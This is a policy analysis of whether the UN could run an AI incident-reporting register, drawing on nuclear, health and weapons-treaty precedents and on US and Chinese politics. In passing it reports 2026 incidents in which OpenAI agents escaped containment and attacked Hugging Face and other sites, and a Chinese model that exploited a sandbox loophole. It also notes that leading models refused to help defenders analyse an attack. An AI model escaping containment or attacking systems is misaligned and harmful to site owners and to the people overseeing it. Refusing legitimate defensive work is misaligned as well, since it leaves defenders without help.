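The software industry has handled dangerous details for decades through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. OpenAI took the first step in this process when it privately warned JFrog. The person who finds a flaw agrees on a deadline with the software's maker. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The maker writes a fix and releases it with a public notice, which gives the flaw a number in a shared catalogue and usually a severity score. The technical details are published then or somewhat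 later.

The practice is good evidence that people can learn from dangerous information if it goes to the right recipients first. It is weaker evidence for reporting to the UN, because the first recipient is whoever can fix the flaw, and governments often hear about it when everyone else does. Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours. Foreign security specialists worry that Chinese intelligence services could use the flaws before anyone fixes them. A UN office that circulated unfixed flaws would give every member state the same opportunity. It could safely circulate them after they were fixed, which would be soon enough for member states to learn from them.

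### The IAEA's database of nuclear thefts

Governments have shared sensitive security reports through a UN-related agency since 1995. The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database collects reports of nuclear and other radioactive material being stolen, lost, smuggled or dumped. Reporting is voluntary, and 145 states take part. Any state may join, including states that are not IAEA members.

The IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States' Points of Contact* (2023) explain how the database handles dangerous detail. Part 1 of each report gives basic facts, including the date, the place, the type of incident, the material, and whether it has been recovered. Part 2 is an account of what happened. All participating states normally see both parts, but the reporting state can restrict Part 2, leaving other states with only Part 1 until it lifts the restriction. International organisations never receive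 Part 2. Each state may allow up to five officials to use the database, so there could be as many as 725 national users. These users may not publish another state's data without that state's consent.

Part 1 is much like the harmless fields in the hospital example, and the agency can draw lessons from it. According to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026), the database contained 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, of which 730 were thefts or attempted thefts. Almost 55 per cent of those happened during transport, and the share rose to nearly 70 per cent over the past decade. Regulators can see from these figures that transport needs more attention, without any shipment's details being revealed to thieves. Participating officials can do more with the full reports, such as using markings or photographs to match seized material to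 a theft elsewhere.

This is the best evidence that a report can be useful without hazardous detail. It also shows that a body can have near-universal membership without letting every member see everything. But it is weaker evidence that governments would trust a UN body with their most dangerous information. The IAEA classes the contents as "Restricted", which covers information whose release could harm the agency's interests, for example by causing "inconvenience and embarrassment". The agency stores separately any documents that a state has marked confidential.

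The subject matter also differs, because a reader can type in a working jailbreak straight from a report, while copying the theft of a radioactive source still requires finding and stealing another one. An AI register would therefore need to withhold more than the nuclear one does.

Participation is also uneven. Only 34 of the 145 states reported an incident in 2025, compared with 32 the year before, though some of the others may have had nothing to report. Elena Buglova, who heads the IAEA's nuclear security division, says three decades of reports have strengthened efforts against trafficking, but the agency is judging its own programme.

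The database would be a poor model for notification. The IAEA asks states to report within 24 hours if possible, but according to the guidelines they rarely manage to. The IAEA did not design the database as an alert system, and urgent messages about nuclear emergencies go through a separate website that operates around the clock.

### Leaks from the UN and from governments

The UN's record on computer security supports the sceptics. On 4 December 2026 its refugee agency, UNHCR, said that a cyberattack had exposed the personal information of 660,000 people in at least eleven countries. The exposed data included sensitive health information about 140,000 of them. *UN Refugee Agency says 660,000 impacted by data breach* (Greig, 2026) lists other recent cases, including a breach of ICAO in 2025 and a ransomware attack on the UN Development Programme in 2024.

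ICTJ's *Data of 600,000 Gaza Households Exposed in WFP Cyber-Attack* (2026) reports that hackers also obtained names, identity numbers and locations from the World Food Programme. Access Now, a digital rights group, criticised the agency for playing down the danger. The group cited an allegation that by the end of May the agency had not assessed the risk to people in Gaza.

Hackers have also breached the IAEA. DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012) reported that the contact details of more than 100 scientists had appeared online after being stolen from an old server. The hackers claimed to have highly sensitive information, according to The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have ‘Confidential’ IAEA Information*, but the agency's head was confident that they had taken nothing sensitive about nuclear inspections.

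Most of the data stolen in these cases was about refugees, aid recipients and experts, and did not come from confidential government reports. A register with a few hundred users would be easier to defend than an aid system that millions of people use, but it would attract more skilled attackers because intelligence services would want to read it.

National governments have similar security problems. Suspected hackers broke into a training system run by South Korea's foreign ministry in April 2025 and exposed the details of up to 10,000 diplomats and officials for nearly ten months. *Personal data of 10,000 diplomats leaked in suspected cyberattack* (Park, 2026) reports that the ministry disclosed this five months after detecting it. In November 2026 someone reportedly broke into Cloud One, a US Air Force computing platform. *US Air Force Cloud One Reportedly Breached* (IBTimes UK, 2026) says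 the scope of the intrusion is unknown. Keeping AI incident reports with national governments would therefore not make them safe.

The number of copies still matters a great deal. Suppose that each government holding a document has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* holders leaks it is then:

**1 − 0.99ⁿ**

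If each holder of a document independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 2 per cent with two holders, 7 per cent with seven and 86 per cent with 193. The 1 per cent is invented, and real governments differ widely in both security and motive. A hostile member would receive the document legitimately, without needing a leak. But the calculation shows why the sceptics' objection is strong against sending complete reports to every member, and much weaker against an arrangement in which only the sender and a UN office hold the dangerous part. If that still seems too risky, the sender can keep the dangerous part and report the rest.

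### What the law lets a government send

Governments also have legal reasons to withhold details. In the United States, officials may classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if its release could damage national security. A company's account of an incident usually can't be classified while only the company has it. Once an agency has the account and adds its own intelligence, the combined record may well be classified. Sending it abroad then requires official permission and a recipient that can protect it.

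A regime like Ortega's would involve security officials within a day, so more reports would probably end up classified. It would also collect reports of near misses that California's law doesn't cover, so the agency would know more than state officials do now but be less free to share it. But Ortega's regime covers only publicly released models, so OpenAI might not have had to report the Hugging Face breach.

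Classification does not rule out reporting to an international body. The IAEA's guidelines assume that some states will treat nuclear incidents as classified, and advise them to appoint contact officers with the necessary clearance. An official can send the basic facts first and add to the report later, for example after a criminal trial.

Export controls are a separate obstacle and can apply to companies as well as governments. American rules treat giving controlled technical information to a foreigner as an export, even within the United States. The controls cover military technology, know-how for producing certain dangerous pathogens, and some technology for breaking into computers. Published information is generally exempt, so a company may be free to post something online that it could not send privately to a foreign ministry without a licence.

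Governments have already relaxed these rules for some cybersecurity work. In 2017 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls, exempted some intrusion technology that people exchange to disclose a flaw or respond to an incident. The exemption, which the United States has adopted, applies to exchanges with those responsible for fixing the problem or coordinating the fix. A UN office that coordinated responses might qualify, but one that only archived lessons might not. Biology has no equally clear exemption, and the details there are often more dangerous.

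The date of an incident, the harm it did and the kind of safeguard that failed are not controlled technology under any of these rules. A government could send these details to the UN without an export licence, unless it had classified them.

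## The argument that reports would be put to political use

A government that is legally free to report an incident may still keep quiet because it worries about how other governments will use the report. Sceptics expect politicisation, meaning that governments would use a reporting system to accuse others, gain an advantage or obstruct, rather than to improve safety. They reason that a government that reports an incident admits that something built in its country failed, and that rival governments gain from making the failure look worse than it was. Governments that see this happen keep their own failures private. A UN body could do little to stop this because it answers to all of them.

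Nobody has made this case at length against AI incident reports, but governments already accuse one another of politicising AI. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reportedly said that China was "highly likely" to frequently use AI for hacking by 2028. In response, China's foreign ministry accused Britain of having long politicised cybersecurity and called for new international rules under the UN, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026).

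Politicisation can work in four ways:

1. Accusation: rivals use a report against the state that filed it.
2. Silence: states expect to be accused or punished, so they don't report.
3. Bloc conflict: groups of states fight over the body's mandate, membership, staff and budget.
4. Vagueness: a body that needs everyone's consent avoids naming anyone.

Each problem needs its own remedy. Removing names from reports might reduce accusations, for instance, but it would not settle a dispute over the budget.

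### Disease outbreaks and COVID-19

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, come closest to the duty to notify that supporters want for AI. Governments rewrote them in 2005, after China had hidden the early spread of SARS. A country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event that may become an international emergency. The 24 hours begin only after national officials make that assessment, so reluctant officials can delay notification by delaying the assessment.

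The Regulations therefore also let the WHO use information from doctors, journalists, laboratories or other countries. The WHO asks the government concerned to confirm the information, and the government has 24 hours to give an initial reply. If the government turns down the WHO's help and the danger is great enough, the WHO may tell other countries what it knows.

The WHO learned of COVID-19 from such sources. On 31 December 2019 its staff found a notice on the Wuhan health authority's website and a post about the outbreak on ProMED, a disease-alert service. They asked China for details on 1 January and again on 2 January, and got an answer on 3 January. The WHO alerted its members on 5 January.

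Two official reviews reported in May 2021. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, chaired by former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, found that doctors in Wuhan had spotted the unusual cases quickly but that the international alarm system was too slow. It thought the Regulations hindered the WHO more than they helped it, and wanted the WHO to have the power to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and to send in investigators at short notice. A separate committee that reviewed the Regulations found that countries hesitate to notify because they fear restrictions on travel and trade. Governments amended the Regulations in 2024 but did not give the WHO a right to enter a country without its consent.

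The fear of restrictions is reasonable. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had stopped flights from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry called this "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Most of the governments involved were on good terms with South Africa and were protecting themselves, not trying to embarrass it. Even so, their restrictions may discourage the next country from reporting about as much as deliberate punishment would.

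The reason China answered late is less clear. It may have feared foreign criticism, or officials in Wuhan may have feared their superiors in Beijing, a fear that would delay a report to any recipient.

The WHO also avoided naming China as the problem. The Associated Press reported in June 2020 that WHO officials had complained privately that January about missing data while the organisation praised China in public. The WHO could have criticised China without a vote, but it needed China to keep sending information. A UN body for AI would depend on the United States and China in the same way, even if it decided everything by majority vote.

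Bloc conflict also affected the response to the outbreak. Taiwan is not a WHO member because China objects, and by 2019 it had been shut out of the WHO's annual assembly for three years. Taiwan emailed the WHO about the Wuhan cases on 31 December 2019, and the two later disputed whether the email was a warning. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but a UN body for AI would probably exclude it too.

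AI differs from disease in ways that partly support the sceptics' argument. A government cannot hide an outbreak for long because cases soon appear in foreign hospitals, but an AI agent's escape inside a company's data centre may leave no trace abroad. On the other hand, a flight ban hurts everybody in the reporting country, while a ban on one AI model would hurt mainly one company, though possibly one that its government is very keen to protect.

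### Yearly reports on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so since 1987 its members have exchanged yearly reports intended to reassure one another. The reports cover high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine factories, unusual outbreaks and past weapons programmes. They are a political commitment, not a treaty obligation, and nobody penalises a country that sends none.

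Fewer than twenty countries reported in the first year, and about 70 did in the early 2010s. Participation didn't pass half of the 183 members until around 2021. Well under half of the countries that report let the UN publish their reports on its website; the rest share them only with other members. The convention's small support office collects the reports but has no mandate to analyse them.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that fear of accusation keeps countries from reporting. The forms take work, and a country with no high-security laboratory may see little point in filling them in. Participation also rose over a decade in which relations between Russia and the West collapsed. If fear of accusation were the main deterrent, participation should have fallen.

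Accusations over such reports are well documented. The US State Department has complained year after year that Russia's reports since 1992 do not show whether it destroyed what remained of the Soviet weapons programme. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories and leaving it out of their yearly reports. Both governments denied the charge. In these disputes, governments criticised reports for what they omitted. A state can therefore be accused whether it reports or not, but careful reporting leaves its rivals fewer omissions to criticise.

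The dispute over Ukraine also shows how consensus produces vagueness. Members held a special meeting on Russia's charge in September 2022, but they could not agree, so the final report recorded no finding. Russia then asked the Security Council for an investigation. Two members voted in favour, three voted against and ten abstained. Neither the meeting nor the vote officially cleared or blamed the accused.

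Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can decide by vote, which made it possible to reach a finding on attacks in Syria but also led to open conflict between blocs. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24, with Russia strongly opposed, to let the technical staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons say who was responsible for the attacks. The two sides fought again that November over the budget. In April 2020 the investigators named the Syrian air force.

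Both treaties deal with banned weapons, and a report or finding about such weapons can be evidence that a government violated the treaty. An AI incident usually begins as a company's failure. The company's home state can attribute the incident to the company, as long as other governments accept the distinction between the company and the state.

### How countries presented the incidents of 2026

Within a week of OpenAI's admission that its models had attacked Hugging Face, commentators were arguing about which country the incident reflected better on. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, an opinion piece in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, argued that closed models are not inherently safer. Beijing Review's *Who's watching the machines?* (2026) went further, saying that Chinese AI security technology had "ultimately neutralized" the incident.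 The article mentioned the breach alongside a reported American use of AI in a military strike on Venezuela.

The Chinese contribution was real but smaller. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, to analyse data from the attack after leading American models had refused the task, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Use of Chinese AI to stop rogue OpenAI agent sparks concerns* (2026). The refusals show how a safeguard that cannot distinguish defenders from attackers leaves defenders without help. But GLM-5.2 was used only to analyse the attack, and OpenAI credited Hugging Face's own security team with stopping it.

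Headlines sometimes made stronger claims than the articles under them. Securities Times carried a dispatch from the state news agency Xinhua on the Scientific Panel's brief under the headline *联合国人工智能小组评估美国智能体“越界”事件* ("UN AI panel assesses incident of American agents 'crossing the line'"), but the text follows the brief closely. The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, reported in its headline that OpenAI's agents had "attacked" a UN website, but its article quoted Alex Stamos, who teaches cybersecurity at Stanford, describing the scans as almost hacking and in fact very aggressive data collection.

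Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, published an account of the German wiki incident on 17 September. The ministry faulted the companies involved for not disclosing the incident promptly, and said similar activity had reportedly appeared on another foreign platform within months. Most of its article described what the agents had done and warned of the risks, and it closed with practical advice, such as stopping a misbehaving agent at once and keeping the records. China Daily's column *Silicon Valley risks spurring AI on with no rein in sight* (2026) blamed American companies for putting speed and scale ahead of safety, and asked governments to require prompt disclosure of serious incidents. Many American critics of the companies would agree.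 Some Chinese coverage had no obvious slant, such as Chinese state television's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident,' calls for AI transparency* (CGTN, 2026), which reads like an ordinary wire story.

American coverage treated the incidents mainly as a domestic matter. Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* that the White House was monitoring the breach. By late September, the trade press was listing the federal agencies whose sites OpenAI's agents had reached, as in DiMolfetta's (2026) *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*. Members of both parties criticized President Trump's limited response, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump under bipartisan fire after OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents go rogue*.

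Trump himself answered by citing the race against China, posting "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" on 21 September, the day the Scientific Panel published its brief. *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (Johnson, 2026) also quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was to make AI companies liable for what they build. A government concerned mainly with winning a race will be reluctant to give its competitor a list of its own companies' failures.

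Chinese officials have some reason to suspect that warnings about AI safety are also attempts to gain a competitive advantage. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reported that on 14 September a foreign ministry spokesperson said "fear-mongering" would disrupt global AI governance, after the heads of several American AI companies had called for slower development. It did not mention that Anthropic's chief executive had also urged the United States to curb China's AI capabilities, a call reported in BNN Bloomberg's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026). Days earlier, American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale "distillation", which means training a model on the output of someone else's. China called the accusation unfounded, according to Global Times' *US should refrain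 from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

A dozen or so articles are too few to show how a whole country's press behaved, and most of the Chinese outlets here are state-owned while the American ones are not. The articles do show that accusations are already common in AI, but these accusations were made without a UN reporting system. Journalists and officials worked from company statements and leaks, and the exaggerated claim about Chinese technology might have been harder to make with an agreed account of the facts. The coverage is better evidence that governments would stay silent about incidents, since an American official who had read it could easily decide that a formal report to the UN would only supply material for more accusations.

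### Russia's conditions

At a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, said that human control is the main way to reduce the risks of AI and that states decide the forms of that control at national level. Russia did not object in principle to international talks, including on military AI, but wanted them to be inclusive, based on consensus and held between states. Repkin also thought it counterproductive to discuss AI only as a source of risk. *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, gives the fullest account of the speech.

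Repkin warned of politicisation by Western states, arguing that they dominate the Security Council and might use it to impose a self-interested approach on everyone else. They already held closed summits on military AI without inviting most developing countries. Three days later Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the General Assembly that the UN should have the central role in discussing rules for international information security, according to Life.ru's *Правила для ИИ и безопасность в сети* (2026).

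Repkin did not discuss incident reporting, so the effect of these conditions on it can only be inferred. Under national control, each government would probably judge its own companies' failures. Consensus would let any member block a finding it disliked, as in the dispute over Ukrainian laboratories. Talks restricted to states would leave out many of the people who know most, such as the independent engineer who uncovered the scans of UNCTAD's site and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, who spoke at the same Council meeting, as Shang and Tan (2026) reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. A register built on Russia's terms could still circulate warnings and accept voluntary reports, but its members would struggle to agree on a finding that any country had failed.

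Russia has insisted less on consensus when it had enough votes to win. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the state news outlet Sputnik, reports that a General Assembly committee approved a Russian resolution on AI in November by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. A Russian diplomat told Sputnik that the text was deliberately free of politics but that Western countries had still opposed it, particularly over technology sharing and development aid. The blocs therefore already disagree about what the UN should do about AI, though no one has yet proposed a budget for a reporting office.

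### Ways to keep reports out of politics

Designers of older systems have tried several remedies, including letting technical staff publish facts without members' approval. Since September 2022 the IAEA has kept experts at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russian forces occupy. They report on damage, power cuts and explosions, and usually do not say who fired. Ukraine would like them to name Russia. But foreign governments have learned for years what condition the plant is in, and they might have learned nothing if the agency had insisted on assigning blame. Vagueness about who was responsible may be acceptable for notification and for rating severity. It is a bigger problem for pooled learning, where the reader needs to know what the developer did wrong.

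Another remedy is to remove names from the reports. This works well in aviation, where hundreds of airlines fly similar aircraft. It would work less well for frontier AI because so few companies build the leading models that readers could often guess which company a report described. Removing names would still help a little, because a government cannot formally quote an anonymous report against a named rival. It would help more with near misses, which usually have no victim who might go to the press.

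Protection from blame is harder to arrange between countries than within one. A regulator can promise not to fine a pilot who reports a mistake, but nobody can stop a foreign minister from quoting a report in a speech. The International Health Regulations only require a country that goes beyond the WHO's advice and significantly restricts travel or trade to send the WHO its reasons and evidence. Many governments ignored this duty during COVID-19. A similar rule for countries that ban an AI model in response to a report would probably also depend on voluntary compliance.

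The best way to handle a state that hides an incident is to use other sources. A UN office could put victims' accounts and press reports to the home state, as the WHO did with the notice from Wuhan. The home state could still refuse to answer, but a refusal on the record would be more damaging to it than staying silent when nobody has asked.

Agreeing on common categories for incidents might reduce accusations. At the same Security Council meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for accurate and timely incident reporting with uniform classification, according to The Paper. Headline writers could still call 16,000 scans an attack, but officials would find it harder to do so if governments had already agreed on what counts as one.

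Some alert systems have kept working between enemies. In 1979, the Soviet Union, the United States, Canada and France began building Cospas-Sarsat, which uses satellites to pick up distress signals from ships and aircraft. It survived the end of détente and still includes both Russia and the United States. UN members also agreed by consensus to create a directory of national contacts for cyber incidents. It opened in 2024, and more than a hundred countries have joined. Both systems are used for messages that are short, urgent and mostly free of blame. They are good evidence that rivals can notify each other of emergencies despite their political disputes, but they provide little evidence about whether rivals would share an honest analysis of their own mistakes.

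### Whether a smaller group would escape

A summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping produced a new channel for reporting AI incidents, but Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, doubts that it will avoid most politicisation. It would if politicisation came mainly from the size of the UN, because two states cannot split into blocs and have no secretariat to fight over. But a state can refuse to communicate with one partner as easily as with 192. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, the Pentagon called its Chinese counterparts on a crisis line, and they declined the call.

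Reports could also be used as accusations in a private channel between the United States and China. Thorbecke cites a finding by the American firm Frontier Security that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, exploited a loophole in its sandbox during a hacking test. Chinese officials might want to keep a report like that from the United States for the same reasons that an American official might hold back a report about OpenAI. The two countries with the most to report are also each other's main rivals, so the problem is worse in a forum that contains only them. One advantage of a private channel over a UN register is that each side would have only one other country to suspect if a report leaked.

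A group of allies such as the G7 would avoid the rivalry with China by excluding it, but would also lose what Chinese companies know. Its members would probably report more candidly, though they would still have commercial reasons to withhold information. Friendly countries can also penalise one another for reporting. Britain, the United States and members of the European Union all had friendly trade relations with South Africa, but restricted travel from it in 2021 after it reported the Omicron variant.

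Leaving countries out also shifts the conflict to one between the group's members and the countries outside it. Southeast Net's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology at the Security Council and wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) described three approaches under way by early October: coalitions of like-minded states, the American-Chinese deal on incidents and the UN's own new institutions. A smaller group could agree on its mandate sooner and say plainly what went wrong in a member's laboratory, but governments outside it would have good reason to suspect that they were hearing only about the incidents its members chose to share.

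## United States opposition and the argument that few reports would arrive

Any UN register of AI incidents, however well designed, would depend heavily on information from the United States, and the American government has rejected UN governance of AI since 2025. Sceptics draw a four-step argument from this:

1. Most frontier developers are American.
2. Washington will not send reports about them to a UN body, and will not make the companies do so.
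3. Other governments would gain little from the reports that remained, and would still expose their own failures by contributing.
4. They would therefore stop too.

The closest published version of this argument is *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, which CSIS, a Washington research centre, wrote after the Dialogue's launch event in September 2025. It concluded that the American rejection made the Dialogue much less relevant in the near term, because global governance means little without the country that leads in AI. The paper discusses governance in general and does not address whether other states would stop reporting incidents.

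### The record since 2025

In February 2025 the United States declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, although it was not binding. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. CSIS points out that American officials had not yet rejected global governance outright.

The United States also allowed the General Assembly to create the UN's new Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue by consensus on 26 August 2025. Any member could have asked for a recorded vote, and the United States asked for one that morning on a different text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics. It cast the only vote against that text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

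Four weeks later, on 24 September, White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). The United States stayed away from the Dialogue's launch the next day.

A month after that, American diplomats took the same position in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) called efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive" and said the United States was ready to engage with other countries to foster innovation.

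On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the Panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2. This time the United States demanded a recorded vote, and only Paraguay joined it in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because of its reservations about the Russian expert. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

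Eight days later, Kratsios led the American delegation to an AI summit in New Delhi, where he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He complained that the UN's Dialogue and similar forums kept up "a general atmosphere of fear".

The OpenAI incidents did not change US policy. On 22 September 2026, the day after the Scientific Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face breach, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," but added that the government would watch the technology closely, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

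Kratsios returned to the Security Council the next day and said that worries about losing control of AI were no reason to pause its development or to "constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He accepted dialogue but said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by the Center on International Cooperation. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic came to the same meeting to ask governments for safeguards.

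Jordan Ryan wrote for the Toda Peace Institute on 13 October that the United States reportedly opposed every candidate then standing for Secretary-General. The next Secretary-General would be in charge of any reporting office inside the Secretariat.

### Washington's reasons

American officials object first on grounds of sovereignty, because they think governments should keep control of their own AI policy. Kratsios told the Council in 2025 that a good future depends on free citizens, cooperation between statesmen and the independence of nations. There is a reasonable case for this position. An American company answers to American courts and, indirectly, to American voters. In the General Assembly, a country with no AI industry has the same vote as the United States, which has most of the industry.

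Kratsios also argued that overregulation stifles innovation. In New Delhi he added that policies focused on speculative risks protect established companies from competitors and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. Large companies can afford compliance departments more easily than small ones.

The third theme is distrust of bureaucracy. In the automatic transcript published as the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Kratsios says that overregulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". In the same remarks, made almost ten months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he lists "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he says hold the technology back.

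Rivalry with China also helps explain the policy. CSIS traces the policy to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the administration complained that many international bodies favoured burdensome rules, promoted cultural agendas at odds with American values and were coming under Chinese influence. The administration would rather set standards by selling American technology abroad.

These reasons are stronger objections to licences and binding rules than to incident reports. A voluntary report does not restrict what a company may build or give UN officials control over anyone, and writing one costs very little compared with training a frontier model.

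The worry that a reporting office would grow into a regulator is harder to answer. An American official with this worry can point out that the UN's own advisers listed information-sharing under enforcement in 2023. Governments could give the office a narrow mandate, as they did for aviation accident investigation, but a later majority in the Assembly could widen it.

Romero and Patrick (2026) call American fears about sovereignty "grossly exaggerated" in *Retreat, Rebel, Replace, or Reform?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that a country exercises its sovereignty when it joins an organisation under its own constitution, and that the United States usually attaches reservations when it ratifies a treaty. They accept that cooperation takes away some of a country's freedom of action, and want Washington to weigh that loss against the benefits.

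### Withdrawals and unpaid dues

On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the UN. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) said they worked against American interests, security, prosperity or sovereignty. For UN bodies, withdrawal means that the United States stops taking part in them and funding them, as far as the law allows. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), adds that the review is continuing.

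Three entries on the list are relevant to incident reporting. AI agents began scanning the statistics site of one, UNCTAD, three months after the order. Another, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, inspired the design of the Scientific Panel. The third is the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments voluntarily report their yearly trade in tanks, warplanes and other major weapons. The register has no inspectors and cannot punish anyone, so the withdrawal suggests that a lack of enforcement powers would not be enough to win American support for a voluntary AI register.

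The IAEA and ICAO are not on the list, although both run reporting systems. Romero and Patrick observe that many of the 66 bodies were small and specialised (one studies lead and zinc), and that the United States has stayed in the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the UN itself. They conclude that the administration is selective, leaving some bodies, obstructing others, building substitutes for a few and staying in the rest on condition that they reform.

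On 22 January 2026, the United States completed its withdrawal from the World Health Organization, which runs the closest existing equivalent to an AI notification system. The WHO lost its largest donor. According to Romero and Patrick, it planned to cut about a quarter of its staff, and China promised it an extra $500 million over five years. The administration had complained of Chinese influence at the WHO, which the US departure will probably increase.

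The UN as a whole is also short of money. Romero and Patrick put American arrears at $4 billion by the spring of 2026, and the United States accounted for more than 95 per cent of overdue payments to the regular budget. For the 2026 financial year, Trump asked Congress to cut contributions to international organisations by 83 per cent, from $1.54 billion to $263.8 million. In April, a House committee approved a bill for 2027 that would give nothing to the UN's regular budget. The UN has already cut its regular budget by 15 per cent, or about $570 million, and eliminated nearly 3,000 headquarters posts.

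A small office with a duty desk and a secure website would cost very little by comparison, but it would need money and staff from an organisation that is losing both. If the United States will not pay, other governments or foundations would have to fund it.

Some of this pressure is a bargaining tactic. In February the administration paid about $160 million of what it owed, and by April it was withholding the rest until the UN agreed to nine reforms, including less business-class travel and more machine translation. Romero and Patrick note that Congress made similar demands in 1985 and 1999, and that both disputes ended in settlements negotiated largely on American terms. Patrick and Zaritsky (2026) are more pessimistic in *The UN Isn’t Declining. It’s Decomposing*. They think the administration has no convincing plan for the "back to basics" UN it says it wants, and that supporting some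 functions while withholding support from others is breaking the organisation apart.

### A simple model of who keeps reporting

The third and fourth steps of the argument are about how other governments would react to American absence. A small model makes the assumptions visible. Suppose a state reports its incidents if

**r × b ≥ c**

The variable *r* is the share of all incident information that states still report, from 0 to 1. The value *b* is what a state gains from seeing all incident information, and *c* is what it loses by exposing its own failures. Only the ratio of *b* to *c* matters, so the units are arbitrary.

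Nobody has measured how incident information is divided between countries, but the Scientific Panel's estimate of computing power can serve as a rough stand-in. According to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026), the Panel found that the United States controls about three-quarters of the computing power behind the world's leading AI supercomputers and China roughly 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for everyone else. Setting *b* at 10 gives the following results.

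| Who reports | r | r × b | If c = 4 | If c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.00 | 10 | Reporting continues | Reporting continues |
| Everyone except China | 0.85 | 8.5 | Reporting continues | Reporting continues |
| Everyone except the United States | 0.25 | 2.5 | Reporting ends | Reporting continues |
| Everyone except the United States and China | 0.10 | 1 | Reporting ends | Reporting ends |

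If a state loses 4 from exposure, reporting ends even if only the United States stays out, because the remaining states would get 2.5 from the pool and lose 4 by contributing. If the loss is 2, reporting continues without the United States but not without both countries. In general, reporting can continue without the United States only if a state's loss from exposure is no more than a quarter of what a complete pool would be worth to it.

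Reducing the harm from exposure is therefore one way to protect the system. Removing names from reports, or letting a state restrict the sensitive part as the IAEA's trafficking database does, might bring *c* down from 4 to 2. But less detailed reports are less useful. If the same measures cut *b* from 10 to 7, the pool without the United States would be worth only 1.75, and reporting would end anyway.

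### China's part in a system without the United States

If the United States stayed out and everyone else reported, China would supply 15 of the remaining 25 percentage points, or 60 per cent of the pool. In every version of the model above, China could then end the system by leaving.

China's public position is encouraging. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight of AI within a UN framework. In September 2025, its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the Security Council that China wanted the UN to play the central role. CSIS sees self-interest in China's position, because UN governance gives it a chance to weaken American leadership in AI and gain support among developing countries.

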